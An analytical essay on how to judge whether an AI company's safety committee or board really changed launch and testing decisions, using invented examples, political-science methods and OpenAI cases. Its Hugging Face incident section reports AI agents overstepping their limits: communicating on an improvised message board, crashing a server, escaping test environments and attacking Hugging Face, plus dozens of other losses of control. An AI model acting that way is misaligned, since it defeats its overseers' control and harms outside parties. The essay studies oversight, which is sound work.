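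The committee's request could also have delayed the launch even if the committee's existence made no difference to the date. Without a committee, the company might have kept an older internal review board that would have blocked the same launch. With that board gone, the committee's request could have been the only thing that stopped a launch on March 1.

Whether a committee's act was an intervention depends on what would have happened if the committee had approved instead. Imagining that the committee never existed helps answer whether the company should have one, but that comparison is much harder to make because it changes years of history. Even approval is not perfectly neutral, since executives who had it might have taken a failed test less seriously. If there is evidence of that, it is better to imagine that the committee postponed its discussion until March.

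### Reconstructing the baseline plan

The baseline plan in this example is what management intended on February 19, the day before the committee's request. Companies' launch preparations leave records, and a researcher with access to them can check several.

| Record | What to check | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Release calendar | The launch date on February 19 and the history of edits | Managers may keep a date they no longer believe in so that staff keep working quickly |
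| Launch bookings | Whether the company was still paying for events or advertising on March 1 | Canceling may cost as much as going ahead |
| Draft announcements | Whether staff were finishing the text, and for what date | Staff may prepare versions for several dates |
| Compute schedule | Whether the company had reserved servers to run the model for users from March 1 | The company may need the servers for something else |
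| Customer commitments | Promises of access by a certain date, with any penalties | Contracts may allow for delays, and salespeople may promise too much |

Actions that cost money are usually better evidence of management's plans than dates in a document. A company that pays a nonrefundable deposit on February 18 for a launch event on March 1 probably still expects to launch. Records that staff copied from the release calendar add little because they aren't independent of the calendar. If the company cancelled its server reservation on February 17, management had probably given up on March 1 before the committee spoke.

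Most launch plans are conditional. The calendar may list March 1, but management may intend to launch that day if the model passes its tests. The baseline therefore has to include what management would have done if a test failed, which the calendar will not show. Levy noted that documents sometimes record what leaders intended to do under various contingencies, though researchers should read them critically. For a model launch, the best sources are probably written release criteria and evidence of whether the company has followed them.

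Lobbying research uses a comparable baseline called the reversion point, the policy that would apply if no new one were adopted. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) found that taking a reversion point into account changed assessments of which groups succeeded, but that different ways of including it led to largely similar findings. If the same is true of companies, leaving out the baseline plan is a much worse mistake than reconstructing it slightly wrongly.

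### Dividing up the delay

In the example, the launch was 31 days late. How much of that delay the committee caused depends on when the company would have launched without the committee's request.

| What management would have done without the request | Launch date without the request | Days the request added |
|---|---|---|
| Launched on April 1, as it had already decided before February 20 | April 1 | 0 |
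| Kept to March 1 until the failed test, then waited until April 1 | April 1 | 0 |
| Kept to March 1 until the failed test, then launched after a quick repair | March 15 | 17 |
| Launched on schedule despite the failed test | March 1 | 31 |
| Launched on schedule without running the test, which the committee had asked for on February 20 | March 1 | 31 |

In the last row, the committee may have caused the delay even if management chose April 1 entirely because of the failed test. If the company ran the test only because the committee asked for it, there would have been no failure without the request. Virmajoki explained that a counterfactual question can hold an intermediate step fixed or let it change, and that either version can be worth asking as long as it is clear which one is meant. Here, the request added nothing if the failed test is held fixed, but the committee accounts for the whole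 delay if the failure disappears along with the request. The second version is the right one for deciding whether the committee changed the launch date.

A researcher may not be able to choose between the rows. Suppose the evidence gives a 50% chance that the launch would have been on April 1 anyway, a 30% chance of March 15 and a 20% chance of March 1. The committee's estimated expected effect is then a delay of 0.3 × 17 + 0.2 × 31, or about 11 days. It is better to report all three possibilities than only this average, because the most likely effect is no delay.

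Finding the largest effect that the committee could have had is often easier. Clarke, in *Process Tracing*, described how the political scientist Henry Brady did this for the 2000 U.S. presidential election. Twelve minutes before the polls closed in Florida's western counties, which leaned toward George W. Bush, television networks declared that Al Gore had won the state. Brady started with 379,000 voters in those counties and estimated that at most 4,200 still planned to vote in the last 12 minutes. At most 840 of them would have heard the news. About 560 of those 840 supported Bush, and at most 56 of these Bush supporters would have stayed home because of the news. An earlier statistical study by John Lott had estimated that Bush lost between 7,500 and 37,500 votes, though that estimate seems to have also covered another premature announcement that evening.

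Limits of this kind can also narrow the estimate of a committee's effect. Suppose delivery records show that the servers needed for the launch did not arrive until March 12. The company could not have launched before then, so the request added at most 20 days. Suppose also that engineers finished repairing the security problem on March 20, and that the company had never launched a model with such a problem unrepaired. The limit then falls to 12 days. But that limit is too low if the engineers worked more slowly because they knew they had until April 1, since they would have finished sooner without the request.

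### When either cause would have been enough

Suppose the committee's request and the failed test would each have been enough to postpone the launch until April 1. If only one of them had happened, the launch date would have been the same, so neither seems to have made a difference when considered alone. If neither had happened, the company would have launched on March 1, so together they account for the 31-day delay.

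This is overdetermination if both causes were acting when management made its decision, for example if executives had both the request and the test result when they met on February 26. It is pre-emption if one cause took effect before the other could. If management decided on February 21 to move the date to April 1, the request caused that decision, and the failed test four days later was a backup cause that did not affect it.

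Levy pointed out a similar problem in history, where a later event may return things to their original course. Many accounts treat a 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku as an important cause of U.S. escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars, because another would come along soon. If he was right, the U.S. would have escalated without Pleiku, though perhaps a little later.

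In a case of pre-emption, a committee can cause a decision without changing its result. The committee caused the company to decide on February 21 to postpone the launch. Without the committee, the company would have made the same decision a few days later, and users would still have received the model on April 1. A chair who credits the committee with the postponement and a skeptic who says it didn't change the launch date can therefore both be right. Pre-emption is still good evidence that the committee has power, because its request would have stopped the launch even if the model had passed its test.

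The details of the outcome, which Wang treated as evidence about its cause, can help determine whether the backup cause would have produced the same delay. If the engineers finished the repair on March 20 and the company waited until April 1 with nothing left to do, the failed test alone does not explain the last 12 days. A launch the day after the repair, well before the date the committee had asked for, would suggest management was waiting for the engineers.

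### Getting what one wanted

A committee may want a delay and get it without having influenced anyone. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, distinguished three ways to study whether lobbyists affect policy: process tracing; attributed influence, which relies on what participants or observers believe about who was influential; and preference attainment, which compares the outcome with what each group wanted. Dür found shortcomings in all three, but also warned against exaggerating the difficulty of measuring influence.

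Researchers can use all three methods to study a safety committee. Preference attainment is the easiest because it needs only a list of requests and outcomes. If a committee asked for five delays and the company postponed all five launches, the committee would get a perfect score. But it would get the same score if executives had already told it each time that they planned to wait. Attributed influence at least uses what insiders know, but committee members have a reason to think their work mattered, and executives may want the public to believe that oversight is strong.

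Dahl had the same problem when ranking 34 U.S. senators by their influence on the Senate between 1946 and 1954. Dahl and two colleagues treated recorded votes as a guide to what each senator had worked for beforehand. Dahl realized that a "chameleon", a senator who always guessed how the majority would vote and voted the same way, would rank at the top without influencing anyone. A "satellite", a senator who simply followed one powerful colleague, would rank as high as that colleague.

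Some theorists call getting what one wants without trying "luck", and *Power and Luck*, by Lukes and Haglund, discusses the proposal to treat it as separate from power. A cautious safety committee at a company with cautious executives is lucky in this sense. Its requests will nearly always succeed, but the real test of its influence is what happens when it and the executives disagree. One launch that executives wanted but postponed because the committee insisted is therefore better evidence of influence than five delays that everyone wanted.

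Dahl wanted to know what senators did before each vote so that he could tell influential senators from chameleons, who predict the majority's position and vote with it. A similar test for a committee needs evidence of what its members and the executives each wanted before they talked to each other. This evidence may be in preliminary opinions, draft agendas and the papers that management sent to the committee. If management's papers already recommended a delay, the committee ratified management's choice.

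### Influence without an act

A committee that never objects may still influence decisions if managers change their plans to avoid an objection. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this "rule of anticipated reactions" in the 1930s. In the early 1960s, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized researchers who studied power only through openly disputed decisions. They drew attention to "nondecisions," in which an issue never comes up because someone keeps it off the agenda or because people expect raising it to be useless. One of their examples was a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting and then says nothing.

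Such influence is hard to reconcile with Dahl's requirement that A act before B responds. Dahl distinguished the base of a person's power, such as a president's right to veto laws, from the means of using it, such as threatening a veto. He described the base as passive until someone exploits it. A committee's right to halt a launch is such a base, but Friedrich's rule implies that the right can affect a company's plans even in a year when nobody mentions it.

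In the earlier example, suppose executives first wanted to launch on February 15 but chose March 1 because they expected the committee to reject a launch without a full set of tests. By February 20, the baseline plan already included a two-week delay caused by the committee. Measuring only from March 1 would miss that delay, which is a real effect of having a committee, though not an intervention.

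Anticipation can also make a committee look more influential than it is. Executives who expect the committee to ask for an extra month may schedule the launch for March 1 when they intend to launch on April 1. The committee asks for the month, the company agrees, and the committee appears to have delayed the launch by 31 days. Records showing that the company had reserved servers only from April 1 would reveal the real plan.

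The trouble with claims about anticipated reactions is that silence fits all of them. A committee that never objects may be so formidable that executives bring it only safe plans. It may also be so weak that they ignore it, or it may simply agree with them. To be testable, the claim needs evidence that would look different in these situations:

- Management had a specific earlier plan, such as a draft schedule with a launch on February 15, and changed it before the committee heard about it.
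- Executives knew what the committee would object to, perhaps because it had rejected a similar plan the previous year.
- Messages from the time give the expected objection as the reason for the change. An executive's recollection two years later is much weaker evidence.
- Management behaved differently when the committee had no say. For example, it may have run fewer tests on products that did not need the committee's review.

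The comparison between products is particularly useful because it could also count against the claim. If the company ran the same tests on products the committee never reviewed, its caution probably came from elsewhere, such as its engineers, customers or the law. The same is true if the tests began before the committee existed.

The right counterfactual is also different here. It is whether the executives would still have dropped the launch on February 15 if they had been confident of the committee's approval. Imagining that the committee approved the plan doesn't help, because it never saw the plan, and imagining that the committee never existed changes too much. There might be evidence about what the executives would have done if the committee's membership or powers changed. For example, if executives began proposing riskier launches soon after the committee's strictest member left, they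 had probably been holding back because of that member.

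## What must the record show if the body intervened?

A committee can influence managers without doing anything, but a claim that it intervened makes more specific predictions. If a governance body changed a decision, all of the following should be true:

- The body knew about the matter before the decision was final.
- It had a power, or could make a threat, that management had to take seriously.
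- Management's baseline plan differed from what the company eventually did.
- The body acted before the plan changed.
- The change matches what the body asked for.

These are hoop tests, so a claim that clearly fails one is probably false, but a claim that passes all five may still be wrong. Clarke described a French study in which Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère examined whether eight government evaluations had influenced the policies they assessed. They used a similar checklist of ten tests to establish whether an evaluation's contribution was possible, probable or intense. The five tests above mostly establish whether an intervention was possible.

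People whose claim fails a test usually offer an explanation, and some explanations are good. Clarke distinguished unavailable evidence, which limits confidence in a claim, from evidence that contradicts the claim. The more researchers modify a claim to fit contrary evidence, the more the new version needs testing. Suppose minutes show that a committee first discussed a model after the company had postponed it, and the chair replies that one member had phoned the chief executive a week earlier. That may be true, but the claim is now about a phone call, and it needs evidence that the call took place and of what the member said.

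### Did the body know in time?

Members cannot object to a plan they have not heard of. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Helen Toner, then a director, testified that she learned of the release from Twitter. A claim that the board's independent directors shaped the launch would fail the knowledge test, at least for Toner. Altman and Brockman, who were both directors and executives, obviously knew, but executives' knowledge of their own plans doesn't count as oversight.

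OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so its executives may have thought the launch too minor to mention to the board. That might excuse their silence, but it doesn't support a claim that the board influenced the launch. The board could still have influenced a launch it didn't know about if it had set a general rule, such as a required safety test for every new product. Anyone making this argument would have to produce the rule and show that staff followed it for ChatGPT.

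In another case, Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, so the evaluation cannot have influenced the decision to start the deployment. But members of the safety board may have known about the model and been partway through their review, so a missing evaluation is weaker evidence of ignorance than Toner's testimony. The safety board could also have influenced later decisions about the deployment, such as whether to continue it.

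A body can also know about a model but be wrong about the facts that matter. Piedmont Exedra reported testimony by the former director Tasha McCauley that the board "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. The jury made no finding on this allegation. If a committee did receive a false assurance like this, minutes showing that it discussed the model would be misleading, because members would not have known there was anything to object to.

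The Hugging Face incident is harder to judge. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents in its test environments had been using an improvised message board, which the company wiped and rebuilt before the breach. In Not For Private Gain's timeline, a team noticed the messages as early as May but did not understand their significance. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required." Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face followed.

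The Safety and Security Committee could have influenced the decision to resume only if it knew about the earlier failures by July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. In September, Not For Private Gain wrote that the public did not know whether anyone had told the committee.

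The New York Times reported that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced the newspaper's summary. But executives can receive a warning without passing it on, and a warning about poor monitoring is different from a report that agents have escaped.

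In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee." The committee could therefore have influenced the review and the decisions that followed, but the announcement is not evidence that it knew anything two weeks earlier.

California sued over the incident on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. It also notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If that account is right, executives could not have warned the committee about the breach while it was happening, but they could have reported the events of June and early July.

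The complaint uses "OpenAI" for both the nonprofit, whose board the committee belongs to, and the corporation the nonprofit oversees. An allegation that "OpenAI" ignored signs could therefore refer to an engineer, an executive or a director, and does not establish that the committee knew of them. The claim has neither passed nor failed the knowledge test. A dated briefing paper sent to the committee before July 7 would settle whether it knew.

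### Did management have to listen?

A claim fails the power test if the body had no authority over that kind of decision and no other way to impose consequences on management for refusing to comply. The body's power also depends on who made the decision. Microsoft carried out the India deployment, for example, so an OpenAI safety board could have stopped it only through OpenAI's executives, a contract or Microsoft's cooperation.

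The Safety and Security Committee has more formal power, but its limits are unclear. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general gave the committee a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has not published the contract's wording or explained which actions it covers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee could have ordered the company to stop an internal test in July 2026. It might instead have threatened to block the model's eventual release, which would have given executives a reason to listen.

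If the body lacked a veto, a claim that it intervened can rest on its informal power. Its members might have been able to resign in public or take their concerns to a regulator. A researcher still needs evidence that management knew they might do so and took the threat seriously.

Management may also disregard a body's formal power. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. Not For Private Gain reports that, as of September 2026, the framework did not include the committee's right to stop a release. This is only weak evidence against the committee, because staff may have been using newer internal procedures. The evidence would be much stronger if executives had launched a model over the committee's formal objection and faced no consequences.

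### Did the plan change?

A claim fails the baseline test if management already intended to do what the company eventually did. If a committee formally requests a delay that management has already chosen, the claim that the committee caused the delay can pass the tests of knowledge and power, and appear to pass those of timing and content, even though the committee changed nothing.

A committee can change a decision even if the outcome matches the company's public plan. Suppose a company has promised four weeks of security testing, its executives privately decide to cut this to one, and the committee insists on four. The public sees no change, but the committee has changed the outcome. This is a legitimate defence of the claim if a draft schedule or message shows that the executives had planned the shorter test. It is also legitimate to point out that a model launched on the planned date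 but with stronger safeguards or fewer users. Arguing that management "might have changed its mind" without the committee is a much worse defence, because no evidence could count against it.

The emails reported by the New York Times show what good baseline evidence could look like. Executives told the two worried employees that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. If a committee had ordered a pause soon afterward and the tests had stopped, those replies would have been strong evidence that management had not already been planning to stop them.

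### Did the body act first and get what it asked for?

The body's act has to come before the change in management's plan, which is often earlier than the change the public sees. If management moved an internal launch date on February 24 and the committee made its formal request on February 26, the claim fails the timing test unless the committee had already made its view known. Committees may tell executives their views by phone and vote a week later, so a note of a call on February 23 would let the claim pass. If the chair instead says that executives moved the date because they expected an objection, the claim is now about an anticipated reaction, and a researcher should test it as such.

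Passing the timing test is usually weak evidence that the body changed the decision. OpenAI announced the committee's oversight of its review in July and new safeguards in August, so the committee acted before the safeguards appeared. Hugging Face, which had reported the attack to law enforcement, and OpenAI's outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, also acted before then. The order of events is equally consistent with any of them having prompted the safeguards.

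The content of the change can be more informative. If the company waited as long as the committee asked but never ran the tests the committee wanted, the claim fails. A partial match may result from a compromise, which is a reasonable explanation if there are records of the bargaining. A body can also cause something it did not request, as when a request for more data delays a launch. But if the body asked executives only to "take safety seriously," almost any later decision would match, so the test would be worthless.

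It also helps to check whether somebody else had asked for the same change. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was joining the nonprofit's board. This gave the board two directors, Christiano and Kolter, who did not also sit on the corporation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, noted that the appointment met a requirement in the agreement with California about six weeks before the deadline. If the nonprofit's board claimed the new seat as its own reform, that requirement would be a good reason to doubt the claim. The requirement would not explain why the board chose Christiano, since the agreement did not specify a person.

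### When does a missing record count against a claim?

Researchers often find no record that a body knew, objected or asked for anything. Clarke repeated an example from Bennett and Checkel in which someone feels for change in a pocket. If they find none, they can be fairly sure the pocket is empty of change, because they would almost certainly have felt any that was there. Finding no newspaper report of a private conversation between two directors is much weaker evidence that it didn't happen.

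The useful number is the probability that the record would be public if the claim were true. It depends on whether anyone would have made the record and whether outsiders could see it. Suppose a committee chair claims to have delayed a model, and a reader initially gives the claim a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 90% chance that the minutes contain an objection dated before the launch schedule changed. If management had already decided to wait, the chance is 10%, since a member might have objected without knowing about that decision. But the minutes are sealed, and any particular passage has only a 2% chance of having leaked.

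The probability of seeing the objection in public is then 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018 if the claim is true, and 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 if it is false. Finding nothing is almost certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is 0.982 / 0.998, or about 0.98, and the claim's probability barely changes. If a court releases the complete minutes and they contain no such objection, the ratio becomes 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11, and the probability drops to 3%.

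Suppose another company's rules require it to publish every order its committee makes to halt a release, and it has done so reliably for three years. A former member says the committee ordered a halt last spring, but the company published no such order. If an order had a 95% chance of being published, the ratio is 0.05 and the probability of the claim falls from 20% to about 1%. This conclusion covers only formal orders. The rules do not cover informal requests, so if the member says the committee made one, the absence of a published order is hardly surprising.

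| What the researcher looked for and did not find | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Claim's probability afterward, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objection in sealed minutes | 1.8% | 0.2% | just under 20% |
| An objection in complete minutes released by a court | 90% | 10% | 3% |
| A formal order the company had to publish | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| An informal request it did not have to publish | 10% | 0% | 18% |

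Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI's commitments includes examples of both kinds. In September it reported that OpenAI had not yet designated a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. The lack of an announcement was good evidence for this, because OpenAI publicizes new directors. It had announced two in July, and it announced Christiano soon after the review. The review also found no public confirmation that directors on both boards had completed their required annual training, but it noted that "none would be expected" and reasonably presumed that OpenAI had complied.

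What the committee knew before the Hugging Face incident, like the training and unlike the appointments, could easily have stayed out of the public record. Companies seldom publish their briefings to directors. OpenAI would also have had a reason not to disclose an early warning, because people would ask why the committee had not acted. If such a briefing had a 10% chance of becoming public by September, a reader who began at 50% and found no record of one should still think there is about a 47% chance that it took place.

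The lawsuit could change this, but only if the state obtains the relevant documents. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications," and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the collection is that incomplete, the absence of a briefing paper is poor evidence that no briefing happened. It would be strong evidence if OpenAI handed over every paper sent to the committee between May and July and none of them covered the containment failures.

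The alleged refusal to produce documents is weak evidence. A company might withhold them to hide that its directors knew nothing or that they knew and failed to act, or because its lawyers resist most demands.

### Which interventions become public?

Companies have reasons to publicize interventions that make their oversight look strong, and few reasons to announce that executives ignored a committee. Suppose a committee makes 20 requests in a year. Executives change their plans because of ten and ignore the other ten. If the company announces eight of the successes and a journalist uncovers one of the failures, the public will know of eight successes in nine requests, even though the committee's real success rate was 50%.

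Litigation can make a board look less involved than it was. Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for times when OpenAI's executives had bypassed the board, and little reason to ask about launches that directors had reviewed properly. The testimony about ChatGPT may be accurate, but it cannot establish how often OpenAI left its directors uninformed. The defense, which called Kolter, was selective too. Reading both sides helps, but neither had any reason to present the many routine cases in which a committee received a report, asked a few questions and approved the launch.

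Disclosure after a scandal is selective in another way. *OpenAI Report Card* noted that OpenAI revealed several other safety incidents only after the Hugging Face breach. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported the complaint's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quoted a company spokesperson who called OpenAI's response since the breach "extensive and transparent" and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

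Both statements could be true, since a company can describe one incident thoroughly and leave out dozens of others. OpenAI probably did not choose the 27 at random, so they may not be a fair guide to the rest. The undisclosed cases might be more trivial, more embarrassing or less well understood. Even if OpenAI revealed that it had promptly told the committee about all 27, outsiders could not assume that it had done the same for the other 50 or more.

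A researcher can reduce this problem by choosing cases before knowing how they turned out, for example by studying every major model a company released in one year. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee had required safeguards or delayed releases. A list of every release the committee reviewed, including those it approved without changes, would be even better. For each release, the list should give the date management first briefed the committee, the launch plan on that date, and any requests the committee made, including requests that executives refused.

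## What evidence would be unlikely if management had already decided?

A claim can pass all five hoop tests even if the committee only approved a delay that management had already chosen. To rule that out, a researcher needs evidence that would be unlikely if management had already decided. Most of this evidence comes from conflict between executives and the committee, because executives who had already chosen to wait would have no reason to fight a request for delay.

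The invented company from earlier planned to release a model on March 3. Its safety committee met on February 26, and the company released the model on March 24. The rival explanation is still that management had decided to delay the release before the committee met.

### Signs of a real disagreement

The most useful document would probably be a launch order that management withdrew after the committee objected. If the chief executive told staff on the morning of February 26 to launch on March 3, and canceled the order that evening, management had almost certainly not decided before the meeting to wait. An order from January would be much weaker evidence, because management could have changed its mind in February without telling everyone. The main alternative explanation is that another event that day led management to withdraw the order. If the model failed a security test that afternoon,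 the order would still be strong evidence against an earlier decision to wait, but the failed test may have changed the plan instead of the committee.

Written objections from executives are also hard to explain if the executives wanted the delay. If the chief executive emailed the committee to warn that a three-week delay would lose the company its largest customer, that would be strong evidence. The same email from the head of sales would be weaker evidence, because the head of sales might oppose a delay that the chief executive had already chosen. Executives could also stage a disagreement, objecting mildly on paper so that the committee looks independent to a regulator or judge. This is probably rare, because an executive who argued against a safety delay will look reckless if the model later causes harm. Complaints that executives sent only to each other are better evidence, because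 executives staging a disagreement would want outsiders to see it.

Executives may instead try to avoid the committee, for example by labeling a new model a minor update that needs no review. They would gain little from this if they already planned to do whatever the committee was likely to ask. But they may also avoid review because they honestly believe the rules don't require it, or because they want to spare their staff two weeks of paperwork. The attempt also supports a claim of intervention only if it fails. Microsoft's early deployment of GPT-4 in India went ahead, so it doesn't support one.

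Whether a split vote is evidence of what management wanted depends on who dissented. If the directors who are also executives voted against the delay, management probably opposed it. Dissent from outside members who wanted a longer delay is no evidence either way. Executives can also stage a dissent as easily as an objection, and whoever drafts the minutes can add, soften or remove a dissent.

Accounts differ on whether Holden Karnofsky, an OpenAI director, abstained or voted against creating the company's "capped-profit" structure, which limited investors' returns. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in a New Yorker investigation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, reported that he voted against it, according to notes from the time. A lawyer for the board then warned that a dissent "might be a flag to investigate further," and the minutes list Karnofsky as abstaining, apparently without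 his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remember an abstention, and it supplied the minutes. Because the accuracy of the minutes is itself in dispute, the evidence to weigh is the employees' memories and the notes. If lawyers tend to smooth over disagreements, a dissent recorded in the minutes is fairly strong evidence of a real one, but the absence of a recorded dissent is weak evidence that everyone agreed.

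If management had already decided on a change, it would be unlikely to have argued against it and lost money by making it. If the company lost a $5 million deposit by moving the launch, the earlier date was probably a real plan. If executives had also argued for keeping that date, they probably did not choose the delay. Staging this evidence would be expensive, but someone other than the committee may have forced the change.

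Farrow and Marantz gave an example from OpenAI's early years. Executives discussed raising money by making national governments compete to fund the company, and grew more excited about the idea, according to people involved and documents from the time. They dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Greg Brockman has said he was not serious about the plan, but if the reporting is right, management gave up something it wanted under pressure from its staff. A director who claimed credit for that reversal would have good evidence that someone changed management's mind, but no evidence that the board did.

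### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

The clearest public example of an attempt to go around a safety body comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, whose video deposition was shown in court in Oakland on May 6, 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered, "No." *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) also reports the exchange.

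Murati checked what Altman had told her with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. She testified that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing." To be safe, she then made sure that the model went through the board. Kwon is known only to have contradicted what Altman had attributed to the lawyers. None of the published testimony describes him taking the matter to the safety board or the directors himself.

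The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the DSB is the safety board). The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, includes questions about this section and refers to it as "the Turbo matter." Sutskever testified that all the screenshots in the section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had supported or opposed its doing so. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only "through secondhand knowledge."

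The story has fewer independent sources than it seems. thezvi's *OpenAI #12* summarizes a Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey, including the denial by Kwon, the head lawyer, that he had cleared the model to skip review. Hagey's account, Sutskever's memo and the deposition may all depend largely on Murati. Sworn testimony from Kwon about what he told Altman would add much more than another article.

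Murati is a fairly credible witness on this point because she had firsthand knowledge of both conversations with her colleagues and testified under oath. She now runs a competing AI company, but Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported her testimony that in 2023 she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board to justify dismissing him. There may also have been a misunderstanding. Kwon could have told Altman, for example, that a review was probably unnecessary if the model had only small changes, and Altman could have left out the qualification. Even then, executives would have disagreed about whether the model needed the review.

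Murati's testimony is strong evidence of a contested review. If everyone had agreed to send the model to the safety board, she would have had no reason to check with Kwon or make sure the review took place. Her testimony also conflicts with the claim by Musk's lawyer that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. On that point, her sworn account of her own actions is better evidence than a lawyer's argument, although the safety board's evaluation would be better still.

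But the testimony is little evidence that the review altered the release. Her account, as Peters reported it, ends with the model going through the board. The board may have approved it that afternoon without changing anything, or required new safeguards and delayed it for a month. Altman's statement to Murati barely helps distinguish these possibilities, because an executive might want to skip a review whether it would only take time or might block a launch. If the chance of such a statement was 0.30 when the review later changed the release and 0.25 when it did not, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2, so the statement would be straw-in-the-wind evidence.

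The safety board also probably did not intervene in the decision to hold a review. Murati, who made sure the model went through the board, reported to Altman and so belonged to management. Having a safety board did have a real effect, because the review requirement gave her something to insist on, but her account includes no act by the board. To show that the board then changed the release, a researcher would need the board's findings on the model and a launch plan from before the review that differed from the eventual launch.

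### Evidence that only looks strong

Companies often describe their oversight with facts that would be equally likely whether or not a governance body had changed anything, such as a unanimous vote. Directors usually settle their disagreements before a formal vote, so the vote may be unanimous because executives gave way after a serious dispute. It may also be unanimous because the committee approved the proposal without reading the papers.

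A statement that a body "reviewed" a release is weak evidence even if it is true, since a committee can review a launch plan and leave it unchanged. Such statements are also sometimes wrong. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

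Vague statements about safety teams' involvement can also mislead, because a company can inform a team without asking for its opinion, let alone following it. Farrow and Marantz reported that in 2024 Altman told an internal meeting that safety teams had been "looped in" on an enormous plan to make AI chips. Jan Leike, who led one of those teams, urged him not to suggest falsely that they had approved it.

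Long meetings are slightly better evidence because an objection takes time to discuss, but a complicated model also takes time, even if everyone likes it. Minutes of a four-hour meeting would be useful if they recorded what the members asked for and what management refused to give.

The existence of a veto helps a claim pass the power test described earlier, but it is not evidence that anyone used the veto or threatened to. A governance body's anger is also weak evidence if it came after the decision. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who now works for Musk's company Neuralink, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with the board. That is evidence of a bad relationship between directors and management, but the complaint came after the launch and so cannot have changed it.

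### How Delaware courts judge special committees

Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, regularly have to decide whether directors truly bargained or only appeared to. A company making a deal with its controlling stockholder typically forms a special committee of independent directors to consider it. If another stockholder sues, a court may have to decide how much weight to give the committee's approval. The usual standard is "entire fairness," which covers both the process and the price. Cleary Gottlieb's *Special Committee Review After Southern Peru Copper* quoted the judge in one leading case as saying that the court must examine "the substance, and efficacy" of a committee's negotiations, as well as its membership and mandate.

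That case included several of the kinds of evidence that look strong but aren't. In February 2004 the Mexican company Grupo México, which controlled the mining company Southern Peru, proposed selling it another mining company, Minera México. The price was 72.3 million new Southern Peru shares, worth about $3.05 billion. Southern Peru formed a special committee that could reject the deal. The committee hired respected advisers and spent eight months going back and forth with Grupo México. It approved the purchase in October, and the full board approved it unanimously the same day.

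Strine (2011), the judge in *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, nevertheless found the deal unfair. The committee's financial adviser, Goldman Sachs, had told it that Minera was worth over $1 billion less than the asking price. The committee looked for valuation methods that would make the price seem reasonable, although it could have rejected the deal or insisted on a lower price. It compared the "relative value" of the two companies, on the theory that the market had overvalued Southern Peru's stock, and used more optimistic cash flows for Minera but not for Southern Peru.

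The final price was 67.2 million shares, about 7% fewer than Grupo México had first proposed. Because Southern Peru's share price had risen, those shares were worth $3.1 billion, slightly more than the original proposal. The committee therefore appears to have won a concession if the price is measured in shares, but not if it is measured in dollars. Strine concluded that the controller, Grupo México, had got what it originally demanded. He had good reason to use dollars, because Grupo México had consistently sought about $3.1 billion.

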